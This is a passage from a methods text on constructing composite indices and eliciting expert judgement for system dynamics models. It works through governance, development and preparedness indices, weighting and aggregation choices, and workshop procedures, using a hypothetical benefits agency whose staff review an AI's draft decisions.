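The benefits agency can now collect a detection rate from planted errors, a score on fixed test claims, a count of reviewers and a survey of claimants, but a manager will eventually want one number. A composite index is a single score made by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre did for the civic competence of 14-year-olds. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the Joint Research Centre co-wrote, is the standard guide. It describes index-building as closer to craftsmanship than to science, and competent people could choose differently at every step. A poor choice produces a wrong ranking in a league table, while in a simulation the error carries forward as the model keeps multiplying the score by other numbers.

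### Indicators that reflect and indicators that make up

The builder should define the concept and its parts before looking at what data exist, and should keep inputs separate from outputs. The OECD handbook gives the example of an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. If the index is meant to measure performance, it should leave out spending, because a country that spent twice as much on the same products would score higher. The agency would make the same mistake if it added training hours to its reviewers' detection rate, since it could then raise its competence score by running courses that taught reviewers nothing.

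The choice of indicators depends on a distinction that Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox set out in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement* (1991). Some indicators reflect a hidden quantity. For example, reviewers might judge a set of test claims, look for planted errors and explain a refusal to an actor playing a claimant. If all three results depend on how well a reviewer understands housing law, they should correlate, because they have a common cause. Dropping one makes the index somewhat less precise but doesn't change the concept it measures.

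Some indicators are components of the quantity being measured, not effects of it. An agency's budget, its number of reviewers and its legal power to demand documents from employers together make up its capacity to do its job, but they need not rise together. An index can combine them even if they are uncorrelated, and leaving out the legal power would change what the index measures. A simple test is to imagine the quantity rising and ask whether each indicator would have to rise too. Better understanding of the law would raise scores on every test of that understanding, whereas a bigger budget could raise an agency's capacity without changing its legal powers.

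Many standard statistical checks favour indicators that move together. Principal components analysis, which looks for the patterns that best summarise a set of variables, gives less weight to any indicator that doesn't move with the others. That makes sense for three tests of one skill, but could remove an indicator that is an essential part of the concept. The OECD handbook leaves open the case of an e-business readiness index in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. If both reflect one underlying readiness, counting both at full weight counts it twice, but both should stay if being online and having a website are separate parts of readiness.

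### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, whose government effectiveness score came up earlier, treat their sources as reflections of something hidden. As Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, explain, the Bank takes more than 400 survey questions and expert ratings from 35 sources and sorts them into six dimensions, such as rule of law and control of corruption. Each source gives one rating per dimension, and the model for a country's rating is

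rating = α + β × (g + ε)

Here g is the country's true level of governance, α corrects for how generously a source scores countries, β corrects for how widely its scores are spread, and ε is the source's error. The estimate of g is a weighted average in which each source's weight is proportional to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of its error.

Suppose two sources have error standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, so their precisions (1 ÷ σ²) are 4 and 1. The model adds 1 for its prior assumption about how countries are spread, which brings the total to 6. The sources therefore get weights of 4/6 and 1/6, and the remaining 1/6 pulls the estimate towards the world average of 0. If the sources put a country at 1.0 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.73. Its 90 percent margin is 1.64 ÷ √6, or 0.67 either way, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.06 and 1.40.

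This calculation assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently. Critics doubt this, since experts at different organisations may read the same news and each other's reports. Kaufmann and Kraay, two of the project's founders, returned to this question and to the choice of weights in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024). In the Bank's latest reply, Jiang and colleagues removed each of the 35 sources in turn, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.96 to 1.00. Giving all sources equal weight produced correlations of at least 0.97 for 2024.

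These results show that no single source or set of weights drives the scores. They don't rule out shared errors, because removing one source leaves in place any bias common to all 35. Kurtz and Schrank object that raters credit governments for recent growth, which would be an error of this kind.

Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack asked in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?* (2010) whether the six scores measure different things, since they are so closely correlated. The World Bank keeps them separate and publishes no overall score. Jiang and colleagues say that an overall score would be too broad to interpret, and that some of the correlation comes from sources that feed several dimensions. Their 2025 revision lets one indicator count towards two dimensions, which they acknowledge raises the correlation further. A modeller who treats regulatory quality and rule of law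 as separate causes of growth is therefore partly using the same survey answers twice.

### Missing data and scaling

Suppose a third of the agency's teams skipped the planted-error test because they were too busy. The agency could drop those teams, fill each gap with the average of the rest, or estimate every missing value several times and see how much the index changes. Dropping them is simple, but the result is unbiased only if the missing teams are a random sample, and busy teams probably miss more errors. Filling in the average has the same bias and also makes the data look complete. Repeated estimation shows the extra uncertainty, but the usual methods assume that the gaps don't depend on the missing values, which no statistical test can confirm.

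The Worldwide Governance Indicators fill gaps by repeating a source's last rating until a new one arrives. This hardly changes the scores, which correlate above 0.99 with scores computed without it, and it makes them somewhat more precise. But Jiang and colleagues note that it may smooth out changes from year to year. Estimates of how fast an institution decays that rely on the series might therefore be too low.

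Indicators in different units then need a common scale. Ranking is the simplest method and ignores extreme values, but it discards the distances between cases. Standardising gives every indicator a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an extreme result still has a large effect. Min-max scaling is easier to read:

scaled score = (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

If the agency's worst office catches 20 percent of planted errors and scores 0, and its best catches 80 percent and scores 1, an office that catches 50 percent scores 0.5. If the best office reaches 95 percent the next year, an office that still catches 50 percent drops to 0.4. Dividing by a fixed reference value or fixing the two ends of the scale in advance avoids this. The Bank now fixes the ends by constructing an imaginary country with the best possible answer from every globally representative source and another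 with the worst.

The kind of scale determines which calculations make sense. On an ordinal scale, such as a rank or a star rating, the numbers show only order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, a given difference means the same amount anywhere on the scale, so averages make sense, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as a number of reviewers, also has a true zero, so twice the number means twice the amount. A multiplier in a simulation expresses a level as a ratio to its reference value, so the level needs a ratio scale. Rescaling an index to run from 0 to 1 doesn't give it a true zero, because the 0 may only be the worst office in the sample.

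### A weight is not the same as influence

Most indexes use equal weights. The alternatives in the OECD handbook come from statistics or from asking people.

| Method | How it sets the weights | For it | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Every indicator counts the same | Simple and open | May hide the lack of any reason for the weights |
| Factor analysis | From correlations between indicators | Reduces double counting | Correlation is not importance |
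| Benefit of the doubt | Each country gets the weights that suit it best | No country can call its weights unfair | Weights differ between countries |
| Budget allocation | Experts share out a fixed number of points | Brings in expertise and builds support | Overloads people beyond 10 to 12 indicators |
| Pairwise comparison | People say which of two indicators matters more, and by how much | Shows how inconsistent the answers are | Eight indicators need 28 comparisons |

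The choice of weighting method can change a country's rank considerably. The handbook applies all five methods to the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries. Finland ranks first under every method, but South Korea is fifth with equal weights and second with pairwise comparison, and Norway ranges from fifth to sixteenth.

The weights in a weighted average determine how much of one indicator offsets a loss in another, though people tend to read them as measures of importance. With weights of 0.75 on independence and 0.25 on expertise, an institution that loses 0.1 of independence can make up for it by gaining 0.3 of expertise. Anyone who sets these weights should be willing to accept that trade-off.

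A weight also doesn't determine how much an indicator influences the final scores, because influence depends on how much the indicator varies. Suppose the agency scores its offices on expertise and independence and gives each a weight of 0.5. Expertise has a standard deviation of 0.2 across offices, independence has one of 0.05, and they are uncorrelated. The variance of the index is

0.5² × 0.2² + 0.5² × 0.05² = 0.0100 + 0.0006

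Expertise accounts for 94 percent of the variation, so the index ranks offices almost entirely by expertise. To give both indicators equal influence, expertise would need a weight of 0.2 and the other indicator 0.8. Standardising the indicators first would also fix this imbalance, but correlation between indicators would still distort the result. If an index gives equal weight to three standardised indicators, and two are near duplicates while the third is unrelated to them, the pair accounts for about 80 percent of the variance, compared with two thirds if all three were uncorrelated.

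*Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) measured how much each indicator influenced several well-known indexes and university rankings, and found that this influence often differed from the indicator's stated weight. An index builder can check for this by reporting how strongly each indicator correlates with the final score.

### Averages, geometric means and minimums

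Suppose institution A scores 0.9 on expertise and 0.1 on independence, and institution B scores 0.5 on both.

| Rule | A (0.9 and 0.1) | B (0.5 and 0.5) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | A surplus fully makes up for a shortage |
| Geometric mean, √(expertise × independence) | 0.3 | 0.5 | A surplus makes up for a shortage only in part |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 | Only the weakest part counts |

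The aggregation rules also respond differently to the same improvement. If institution A raises its independence from 0.1 to 0.2, its geometric mean rises from 0.30 to 0.42. If it raises its expertise from 0.9 to 1.0, the geometric mean rises only to 0.32. The arithmetic mean rises by 0.05 either way, and the minimum rises only in the first case. Another family of methods counts only how many indicators favour one institution over another, so a large lead on one indicator can't make up for losses on others. This calculation becomes slow when there are many institutions to rank.

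The right way to combine indicators depends on how they work together, and sometimes no index is needed. Suppose expertise is the share of errors that reviewers find, and independence is the share of those errors that they have the authority to correct. Out of 100 errors, institution A's reviewers find 90 and correct 9, while institution B's find 50 and correct 25. Multiplying the two shares gives the percentage of all errors that get corrected, so nobody has to choose weights.

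Unlike an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean can rank institutions differently depending on where a scale's zero is placed. Suppose the assessors had put the zero of the independence scale lower, so that every institution scored 0.5 more on it. A would have 0.9 and 0.6, and B would have 0.5 and 1.0. The arithmetic means would still be equal, at 0.75. The geometric means would be 0.73 for A and 0.71 for B, so A would overtake B although neither institution had changed. A geometric mean therefore needs scales whose zeros are not arbitrary.

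In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) changed its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. According to UNDP's *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010), the purpose was to make it harder for a high score in one dimension to make up for a low one in another. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), on a blog of New York University's Development Research Institute (DRI), a critic showed that with the same data, the new formula alone sharply lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. DRI's *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa* had defended the change on the ground that a method should be judged by its principles, whichever region it makes look worse.

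The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the principles. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, argued that the new formula put far less value on longer life in poor countries. UNDP's limits for each indicator are enough to check this. Under the old formula, the rise in income per person that offset the loss of one year of life expectancy was

income × ln(400) ÷ 60

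Under the new one it is

income × ln(income ÷ 163) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

In 2010 the Human Development Index switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, which was meant to limit how far a gain in one component could make up for a loss in another. For a country with an income of $300 a head and a life expectancy of 47 years, the extra income needed to offset one lost year of life expectancy fell from about $30 a head under the old index to about $7 under the new one. For a country with $40,000 and 80 years, it fell only from about $4,000 to $3,700. The new income scale starts at $163, so a country just above that floor has an income score close to zero, and each extra dollar raises its index a great deal. As a result, the poorest countries can make up for worse health with very little extra income.

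### Checking an index against outcomes

Robustness checks repeat the whole calculation with other reasonable indicators, gap-filling methods, scales, weights and combination rules, and report a range of scores for each case. An index can pass all of these checks and still fail to predict outcomes. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their preparedness for epidemics. The United States ranked first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54.0. By the end of 2020, the United States and the United Kingdom had each reported more than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people, and New Zealand had reported about 5 per million.

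*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, compared 177 countries and found no meaningful association between preparedness indexes and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people was associated with lower infection rates. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) instead used estimates of excess deaths, adjusted for the age of each population, and found that higher index scores were associated with lower mortality. Both findings are correlations. The second may be fairer to the index, because the index scores countries partly on testing, and countries that test more also report more deaths.

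The index's structure could explain part of the American result. The United States ranked 175th on access to health care, but averaging lets high scores for laboratories and planning documents offset that. If people with symptoms avoid doctors because of the cost, good laboratories don't receive their samples.

### Problems that arise in a simulation

Hiring adds reviewers and practice adds skill, but nothing adds points directly to a competence index. Someone who models the index as a stock has to invent a flow that mixes hiring, training and resignations, and the model then loses information about what happens next. Suppose the agency's index is the average of its staffing and its reviewers' skill, each relative to this year's level. In one future, staffing has dropped to 0.6 and skill is still 1, and in another the values are reversed. The index is 0.8 in both, and real capacity is also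 the same, at 30,000 proper checks a month. But if, for illustration, recruitment takes six months and rebuilding skill takes three years, the agency recovers in the first future in a sixth of the time.

Ranks are worse than scores because they also depend on how everyone else scores. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 countries each year on how easy their regulations made it to run a company. According to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review*, about 490,000 data points a year went into 41 indicators. In October 2017 the draft of the next edition put China 85th, down from 78th, although its score had improved, because countries close to it had improved more. A model that used rank to measure regulation would have shown China's regulation getting worse. Ranks also can't be added or multiplied, since a gain of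 seven places may take a large reform at one point in the table and a tiny one at another.

Small changes to the data can move a country's rank in a composite index, as happened with the World Bank's Doing Business index. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a law firm's report to the Bank's board, found that senior staff had looked for ways to raise China's position after Chinese officials voiced concern about it. The Doing Business team changed three data points, which added nearly one point to China's score and moved it back to 78th. In *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), an outside panel recommended publishing the indicators without the overall index or the rankings. The panel considered the weights arbitrary and pointed out that for some indicators, such as corporate tax rates,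 lower is not always better. The World Bank (2021) discontinued Doing Business on 16 September 2021.

A relative score can miss a change that affects every country equally. The Worldwide Governance Indicators fixed the world average at zero in every year until the 2025 revision, which lets the average move. Under the old method, if governments everywhere had become less competent at the same pace, no country's score would have changed. Kaufmann and Kraay defended the fixed average with evidence that global trends had been negligible, which was reasonable for comparing countries. But a fixed average would make the index unsuitable for measuring gradual disempowerment, since the hypothesis is about a loss that could happen in all countries at once.

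Even an index on a fixed scale can double-count a variable that appears elsewhere in the model. Suppose a model predicts correct decisions by multiplying staffing by a competence index, and staffing makes up half of that index. A 20 percent cut lowers staffing to 0.8 and the index to 0.9, so the model predicts a 28 percent loss when the true effect might be 20 percent. A model that predicts growth from both income and the Human Development Index has the same fault, because the index includes income. The OECD handbook recommends removing output per head from an index before correlating the two, and a modeller should do the same for every variable that appears both in the index and elsewhere in the model.

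### When to keep separate stocks

Separate stocks are better than one index whenever the parts fill and drain through different flows, take different times to recover, respond to different decisions or affect different things. Staffing and skill differ in the first three ways, so the agency should model them as two stocks and multiply them to get capacity. A manager's memo can change the reviewers' authority to correct a draft, so that authority isn't the same kind of stock and enters the product as a third factor. Somebody then has to measure three numbers instead of one, but a value of 0.5 is interpretable for each.

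Combining indicators into one index is reasonable when they all reflect a single hidden quantity, as several tests of the same skill do. The index is then best used as a measurement to compare with the simulated stock. The comparison has to allow for the index's margin of error, which can be large compared with real change. Between 2004 and 2024, only about 7 percent of country scores in the Worldwide Governance Indicators improved by more than their margins of error, and about 6 percent declined by that much. For most countries, a modeller who tuned a stock to follow every movement in the score would be fitting noise.

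An index can also belong in a model as its own variable if people react to it. Alfaro and colleagues cite a draft evaluation that linked *Doing Business* to 681 World Bank projects worth $15.5 billion, and report that some governments made minor technical changes to improve their position with little effort. If the agency's managers receive bonuses based on a published competence index, the model needs both that index and the reviewers' actual skill, because managers who spend training time on the test claims can raise the index while skill falls.

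## Eliciting unmeasured relationships from experts

The benefits agency can plant errors among its reviewers' cases to find out what share the reviewers catch at today's load of 2. Managers deciding how many reviewers to hire also need to know what the share would be at a load of 1.5 or 1, and how far it would drop at 3, but the agency has no records from those conditions. Its reviewers, team leaders and auditors have some idea from busy and quiet months and from earlier jobs. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting that knowledge, so that a second person can see where each number came from.

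### Drawing the curve point by point

A table function usually consists of 5 to 15 numbers, which is a lot to guess at once. Graham's MIT paper *Parameter Formulation and Estimation in System Dynamics Models* splits the task into estimating the value and slope at each end of the curve, estimating the value at a normal point, and joining them with a smooth line. His example is a multiplier for house-building in a growing city, which depends on the fraction of land occupied. He defines 80 percent occupied as normal, so the multiplier is 1 there. It has to be 0 when no land is left, whatever the demand. He puts it at 0.4 when the land is nearly empty, because the area has no roads, sewers or schools yet and builders can't count on buyers. The curve must be steep just before full occupation, since a little free land is enough for construction to start again.

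The agency can follow the same procedure (all its numbers are invented, as before).

1. Name both axes and their units. The horizontal axis is load, the monthly decisions divided by the reviewers' capacity. The vertical axis is the share of errors in the AI's drafts that reviewers catch, counting only errors visible in the file.
2. Divide each quantity by its reference value. Load is already a ratio, and it equals 1 when cases match capacity. At that load, reviewers who meet the agency's standard catch 80 percent of errors, so the vertical axis becomes the share caught divided by 0.8. The curve now passes through (1, 1) by definition, and nobody has to guess that point.
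3. Fix the extremes by physical or logical limits. Reviewers can't catch more than all the errors, so the curve can't rise above 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, however little work they have. It can't fall below 0. At a load of 20, a reviewer would have under two minutes per case instead of 36, so the curve should be close to 0 by then.
4. Settle the direction and the slope. Extra cases don't help reviewers catch a larger share of errors, so the line should never rise. How steeply it falls beyond 1 is the main thing the experts have to judge.
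5. Fill in the points between, with a range at each. The expert gives a best guess, and also a low and a high value that they would be surprised to see the truth fall outside.

Dividing by reference values also keeps the curve valid when the units change. The documentation of the simulation package Vensim gives the example of a curve that takes the raw number of rabbits. It stops working if somebody counts them in thousands, but a curve that takes the population relative to what the land can support still works. The points should also extend past any load the simulation could reach, because Vensim holds the output at its last value beyond the last point, as Kleemann, Dianati and Pedercini point out in *Elasticity formulations*. This caused the simulated aardvark population in Martin's model to grow without limit.

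Simple arithmetic gives a benchmark for the slope. At a load of 2, reviewers could check every second case properly and pass the rest unread. They would catch 40 percent of all errors, half the 80 percent they would catch by checking every case properly, so the ratio is 0.5. For any load above 1, this way of working gives a ratio of 1 ÷ load.

An expert who says 0.35 at a load of 2 is therefore claiming that something else goes wrong, such as fatigue or haste, and the facilitator can ask for evidence. If reviewers still check half the cases, 0.35 means they catch 56 percent of the errors in those cases instead of 80. If they skim every case in half the time, it means they catch 28 percent of all errors. Planting errors in the drafts would show which description is closer, and comparing the first and last hours of the day would show whether fatigue is involved. An expert who says 0.65 also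 needs to explain why. Perhaps reviewers can tell which drafts look risky and check those, which the agency could test by comparing the error rate in the cases they pick with the rate in a random sample.

Suppose three people fill in the curve:

| Load | Benchmark | Team leader | Auditor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
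| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

These ratios are easier to judge when translated back into errors. If one draft in ten is wrong, the benchmark has the staff catching 4,000 errors a month at any load from 1 upwards. On the team leader's curve they catch 5,200 at a load of 2 and 6,000 at a load of 3. On the reviewer's curve they catch 2,800 and then 1,800. So the reviewer believes that extra cases reduce the total number of errors caught, not only the share. This is a stronger claim than it seems when expressed as 0.35, and the reviewer may want to reconsider or defend it.

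### What to ask

Graham distrusts sharp bends in a curve like this one because it combines many separate processes, which are very unlikely to all change at exactly the same point. The benchmark bends sharply at a load of 1, where the staff run out of time, but in a real office some teams run out before others, so the true curve probably starts to fall a little before that.

Graham's own housing curve rises to 1.5 when half the land is occupied and then falls to 0, because it combines the benefit of nearby roads and schools with the shortage of sites. He keeps it as a single table but recommends splitting any more complicated curve and estimating its parts separately. Kleemann and colleagues, following Sterman's textbook, are stricter. They say that a curve that changes direction usually mixes several causes, and that each should have its own curve. By that rule, if an expert at the agency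 says that reviewers also miss errors when they have too little to do, boredom needs a separate curve.

Experts should be asked about what they have watched, because they know more about that than about what a whole system will do. Graham gives the example of experts who predicted how long international trade would take to adjust after a currency realignment in the early 1970s. Their opinions differed from statistical estimates by about a factor of two. Graham was surprised that the gap was so small, because the experts had to work out in their heads how pricing, production, hiring and marketing would affect one another. The agency should therefore ask a reviewer how many of 20 planted errors a colleague would find on a day with twice the normal number of cases, and use the simulation to predict when the agency's quality will collapse.

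An expert who can't estimate a quantity directly may still know the facts needed to calculate it. Few people could say how many young a rabbit population produces per rabbit each month, but Graham estimates this from rough facts that many people know. A mature female has about four surviving young every five months, and half of mature rabbits are female, so the rate is about 0.4 young per mature rabbit per month. In a fast-growing population perhaps half the rabbits are mature, so the rate for the whole population is about 0.2 young per rabbit per month.

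Sometimes one number can replace the whole table. Kleemann and colleagues recommend a constant elasticity, the percentage change in the output for each 1 percent change in the input, where it fits:

output ÷ reference output = (input ÷ reference input)^elasticity

The agency's benchmark, 1 ÷ load, has an elasticity of −1. The reviewer's 0.35 at a load of 2 implies ln(0.35) ÷ ln(2) = −1.51, and the team leader's 0.65 implies −0.62. With an elasticity, the facilitator can ask one question instead of five, and the modeller can vary one number instead of a table. But the formula has no ceiling. At a load of 0.5, an elasticity of −1 puts the output at 2, which would mean reviewers catch 160 percent of the errors. Kleemann and colleagues warn that elasticities can't readily represent effects that level off, so the agency could use an elasticity only above a load of 1 and a separate rule below it.

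### Ford and Sterman's workshops

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation to Improve Mental and Formal Models* (Ford and Sterman, 1997), a working paper that became a journal article in 1998, turns this kind of questioning into a procedure for groups, with nine steps in three phases.

In the positioning phase, the facilitator explains what the model is for, picks a single relationship, defines its two axes and units, and works through an example from a different field. In the description phase, the experts work alone and silently. They picture the process, tell themselves the story of what happens, and make notes. Then they write down anchor points, with a reason for each. These are values that are fixed by a physical constraint or a definition, or that they feel sure of. After that, they plot the points and draw the line between them. In the discussion phase, the group compares the curves, each expert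 explains their own, and everyone looks for why they differ. The facilitator doesn't push for agreement.

Ford and Sterman elicited relationships from experts on a computer chip development project they call Python. They needed curves showing how much of one job people can start when a given share of an earlier job is complete. To illustrate this for the engineers, they used the steel frame of a ten-storey building. Finishing each floor allows work on the next, so once 10 percent is complete, work can proceed to 20 percent. They held seven workshops of about 45 minutes, each with two to five developers and managers, and collected 23 individual estimates for seven curves.

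For the link between defining the product and designing it, the strategic marketing representative thought designers could do most of their work after seeing very little of the specification. The designer and the design manager thought they needed about half of it before they could do anything significant. The marketing representative's curve and the designer's were more than 50 percentage points apart for most of the phase. The workshop led to a lively discussion in which both sides came to understand the source of their earlier conflicts.

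In another workshop, three experts agreed verbally on how the design work unfolds but drew different curves. After discussion, they added a flat stretch at the start because most of the 17 blocks of code could not begin until the initial blocks, about a fifth of the total, were nearly finished. A process engineer's first curve broke a logical limit, and the engineer redrew it when the group examined it.

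Twenty of the 23 estimates came with separate written anchor points, so the engineers could evidently follow the procedure, but it is harder to tell whether their curves were right. Ford and Sterman report that the curves let them calibrate the model better than their own guesses had, and that participants found the model more credible. However, they did not compare the procedure with any other, and they describe the project as an initial test. The setting was also favourable, because the engineers had over ten years' experience on average and were drawing a process they worked in every day. The agency's reviewers are in a similar position when they describe overload, but few people have comparable experience of, say, a ministry losing its ability to govern.

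### Combining the experts

The three curves average 0.49 at a load of 2, almost exactly the benchmark. Of the three experts, only the auditor roughly believes that reviewers check half the cases properly and nothing else changes, but a modeller who saw only the average would draw that conclusion.

Ford and Sterman kept the individual curves and used the differences between them to decide how widely to vary each relationship in later tests. Other methods produce a combined answer. In the Delphi method, which the guide *Expert elicitation* lists among the leading protocols, experts judge separately, see a summary of everyone's judgements and then judge again. Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley's Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies more on discussion. Each expert first writes down a plausible range and a middle value in private. The facilitator then shows the group all the answers,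 and the experts discuss their reasons and agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. Nobody has to give up their own view, which makes agreement easier. A confident speaker can still sway the group, but comparing the result with the private answers shows how far people moved.

Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights the experts by how well they do on test questions. The questions are close to the subject, and the facilitator knows the answers but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, one with a 50 percent chance and one with a 95 percent chance. These divide the possible answers into four bands. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers should land in them. The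 score is the probability that an expert who really was well calibrated would miss those proportions by at least as much as this one did:

calibration score = P(χ² > 2N × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p))

Here N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a band, p is the share that should have, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Suppose the auditor answers ten questions and the truth falls five times in each of the two middle bands. The sum is 0.105, and the score is about 0.55. For the team leader, the truth falls below the range three times, above it twice, and in the two middle bands two and three times. The score is then about 0.014. The team leader may know as much about the work as the auditor but gives ranges that are far too narrow. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't score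 well by giving ranges that cover everything, and he can drop experts who fall below a threshold.

The agency has plenty of material for these questions, including the share of last year's appeals that succeeded and the median time per check in March. The best question would ask for the planted-error result at today's load, provided that the managers keep that result secret until the experts have drawn their curves.

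There is good evidence that this weighting helps, though much of it comes from people who developed or use the method. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. They set the weights using 80 percent of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness. The gain came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did better on calibration alone. Equal weights may therefore be safer for a modeller who mainly wants to avoid ranges that miss the true value.

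Neither approach was designed specifically for curves. *Expert elicitation* notes that points on the same curve depend on each other and that a model should reflect this. An expert who thinks overload is severe at 2 will also think so at 3, so combining the points one by one can produce a curve that none of the experts believes. The agency could avoid this by using each expert's whole curve in a share of the simulation runs equal to that expert's weight.

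Experts may also have a stake in the answer. A team leader who has been asking for more staff has a reason to draw a steep curve, and a manager who has promised savings has a reason to draw a flat one. Hanea and colleagues argue that modellers should ideally keep facts and values as separate as possible. In a workshop, this means asking what share of errors people catch at a load of 2 before anyone discusses what share is acceptable.

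### When several effects act at once

Suppose the agency now has a curve for overload and another for inexperience. At a load of 2, overload alone cuts the share of errors caught to 0.5 of its reference value. A wave of new recruits alone would cut it to 0.6. The model also needs a rule for when both occur, and modellers often multiply the two effects without asking whether that is appropriate.

Coyle, in the keynote that criticised the Maya model, showed how much the result depends on the way multipliers are combined. Three multipliers of 0.5 have a combined effect of 0.125 if they multiply, but 0.5, four times as much, if the worst factor dominates and the others add nothing. He had seen equations with as many as ten multipliers. Ten multipliers of 0.5 give 0.000977, which is about 500 times too small if the worst factor dominates. Multiplying also compounds uncertainty. If each of three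 multipliers could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their product could lie anywhere between 0.064 and 0.216.

Road engineers have the same problem when they make several safety improvements to one stretch of road. Each improvement has a crash modification factor (CMF), the number of crashes expected afterwards as a fraction of the number before. The Texas transport department's *Examples of Applying Multiple CMFs* combines factors of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.80 by four methods. The table also includes a plain average and the agency's two effects.

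| Rule | Road: 0.95, 0.65, 0.80 | Agency: 0.5, 0.6 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (or strongest) factor only | 0.65 | 0.50 | The other factors change nothing |
| Multiply | 0.494 | 0.30 | Each factor takes the same fraction of whatever is left |
| Add the reductions | 0.40 | 0.10 | Each factor removes a fixed amount |
| Multiply, then raise to the power of the smallest factor | 0.632 | 0.55 | The effects largely overlap |
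| Average | 0.80 | 0.55 | One factor can make up for another |

Two of these rules give an absurd answer for the agency. The average is 0.55, which would mean that an overloaded office catches errors better with the recruits than without them. Raising the product to the power of the smallest factor has the same fault here. With more factors, adding the reductions can give a negative result, such as −0.5 for three multipliers of 0.5.

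TxDOT's *Multiplicative Method* allows effects to be multiplied only when they are independent and do not overlap. Overlap is hard to avoid when the same experts draw every curve. When the reviewer says 0.35 for overload, they may be thinking of last spring, when the office was both overloaded and full of recruits. Multiplying by a separate curve for inexperience would then count their inexperience twice. To prevent this, the facilitator should ask about each effect with everything else at its reference level, for example "twice the cases, but the same people as now". Likewise, if the model already lowers capacity as skill slowly fades, the overload curve should cover only the immediate effect of a heavy load on reviewers.

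The agency can find out which rule applies in three ways. The first and easiest is to work through the mechanism. For instance, the share of errors that reviewers can correct is the share they find multiplied by the share of those they are allowed to correct. If every decision needs both a reviewer and a complete file, the scarcer of the two limits the pace, so extra reviewers won't speed up decisions when files arrive at half the normal rate.

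The group can also ask the experts about combinations directly. If overload has already halved the share of errors caught, would replacing the recruits with experienced staff still help? An expert who says no believes in the worst-factor rule. If an expert says yes, the group can ask for a number with both problems present and compare it with 0.30 and 0.50.

The surest way to choose between the two rules is a trial with four groups of reviewers: experienced staff with a normal load, experienced staff with a heavy load, inexperienced staff with a normal load, and inexperienced staff with a heavy load. If the first group catches 80 percent of planted errors, multiplying predicts that the last group will catch 24 percent, and the worst-factor rule predicts 40 percent. With 150 planted errors, the last group's catch rate has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points either way, which is about precise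 enough to tell the two predictions apart.

If none of this is possible, the model should run under both rules. It should also have few multipliers, since each one adds an untested assumption about how it combines with the rest.

### Experience in the field

McLucas, in *Incorporating Soft Variables Into System Dynamics Models*, describes a modeller who skipped all of this. McLucas had come across a management training simulator with around 60 variables, about 20 of them soft. One equation set an organisation's performance equal to its people's qualifications multiplied by their motivation. Nobody had said what scale motivation was on, or why the two should be multiplied. Reviewers accepted a paper on the simulator for an international system dynamics conference, and McLucas worried that managers who trained on it would never see the equation and would learn false lessons from it.

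His own proposal is to put every soft variable on a scale from 0 to 1, draw a curve for each link with an expert panel, and add the effects on each variable using weights that sum to 1. He admits that he has not tested the assumption that effects add. Because the weights sum to 1, the result is a weighted average, so a second, milder problem can make it look better, as in the table above. He also acknowledges other difficulties, including whether anyone can say what the values on these scales mean. The method is useful as a list of what has to be decided, but it is not yet a solution.

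Practitioners at a European bank made more progress by asking a narrower question. *Quantifying the Soft Issues* (Akkermans, 1995) describes how Akkermans helped the bank decide which loss-making neighbourhood branches to close. The savings were easy to calculate, but local managers objected that nobody knew how customers would react. The project team defined five levels of customer irritation by what customers would do at each level. At level 1 nobody reacts, and at level 3 many customers complain and some approach the managers. At level 4 the complaints reach the local newspapers, and at level 5 customers organise against the closure.

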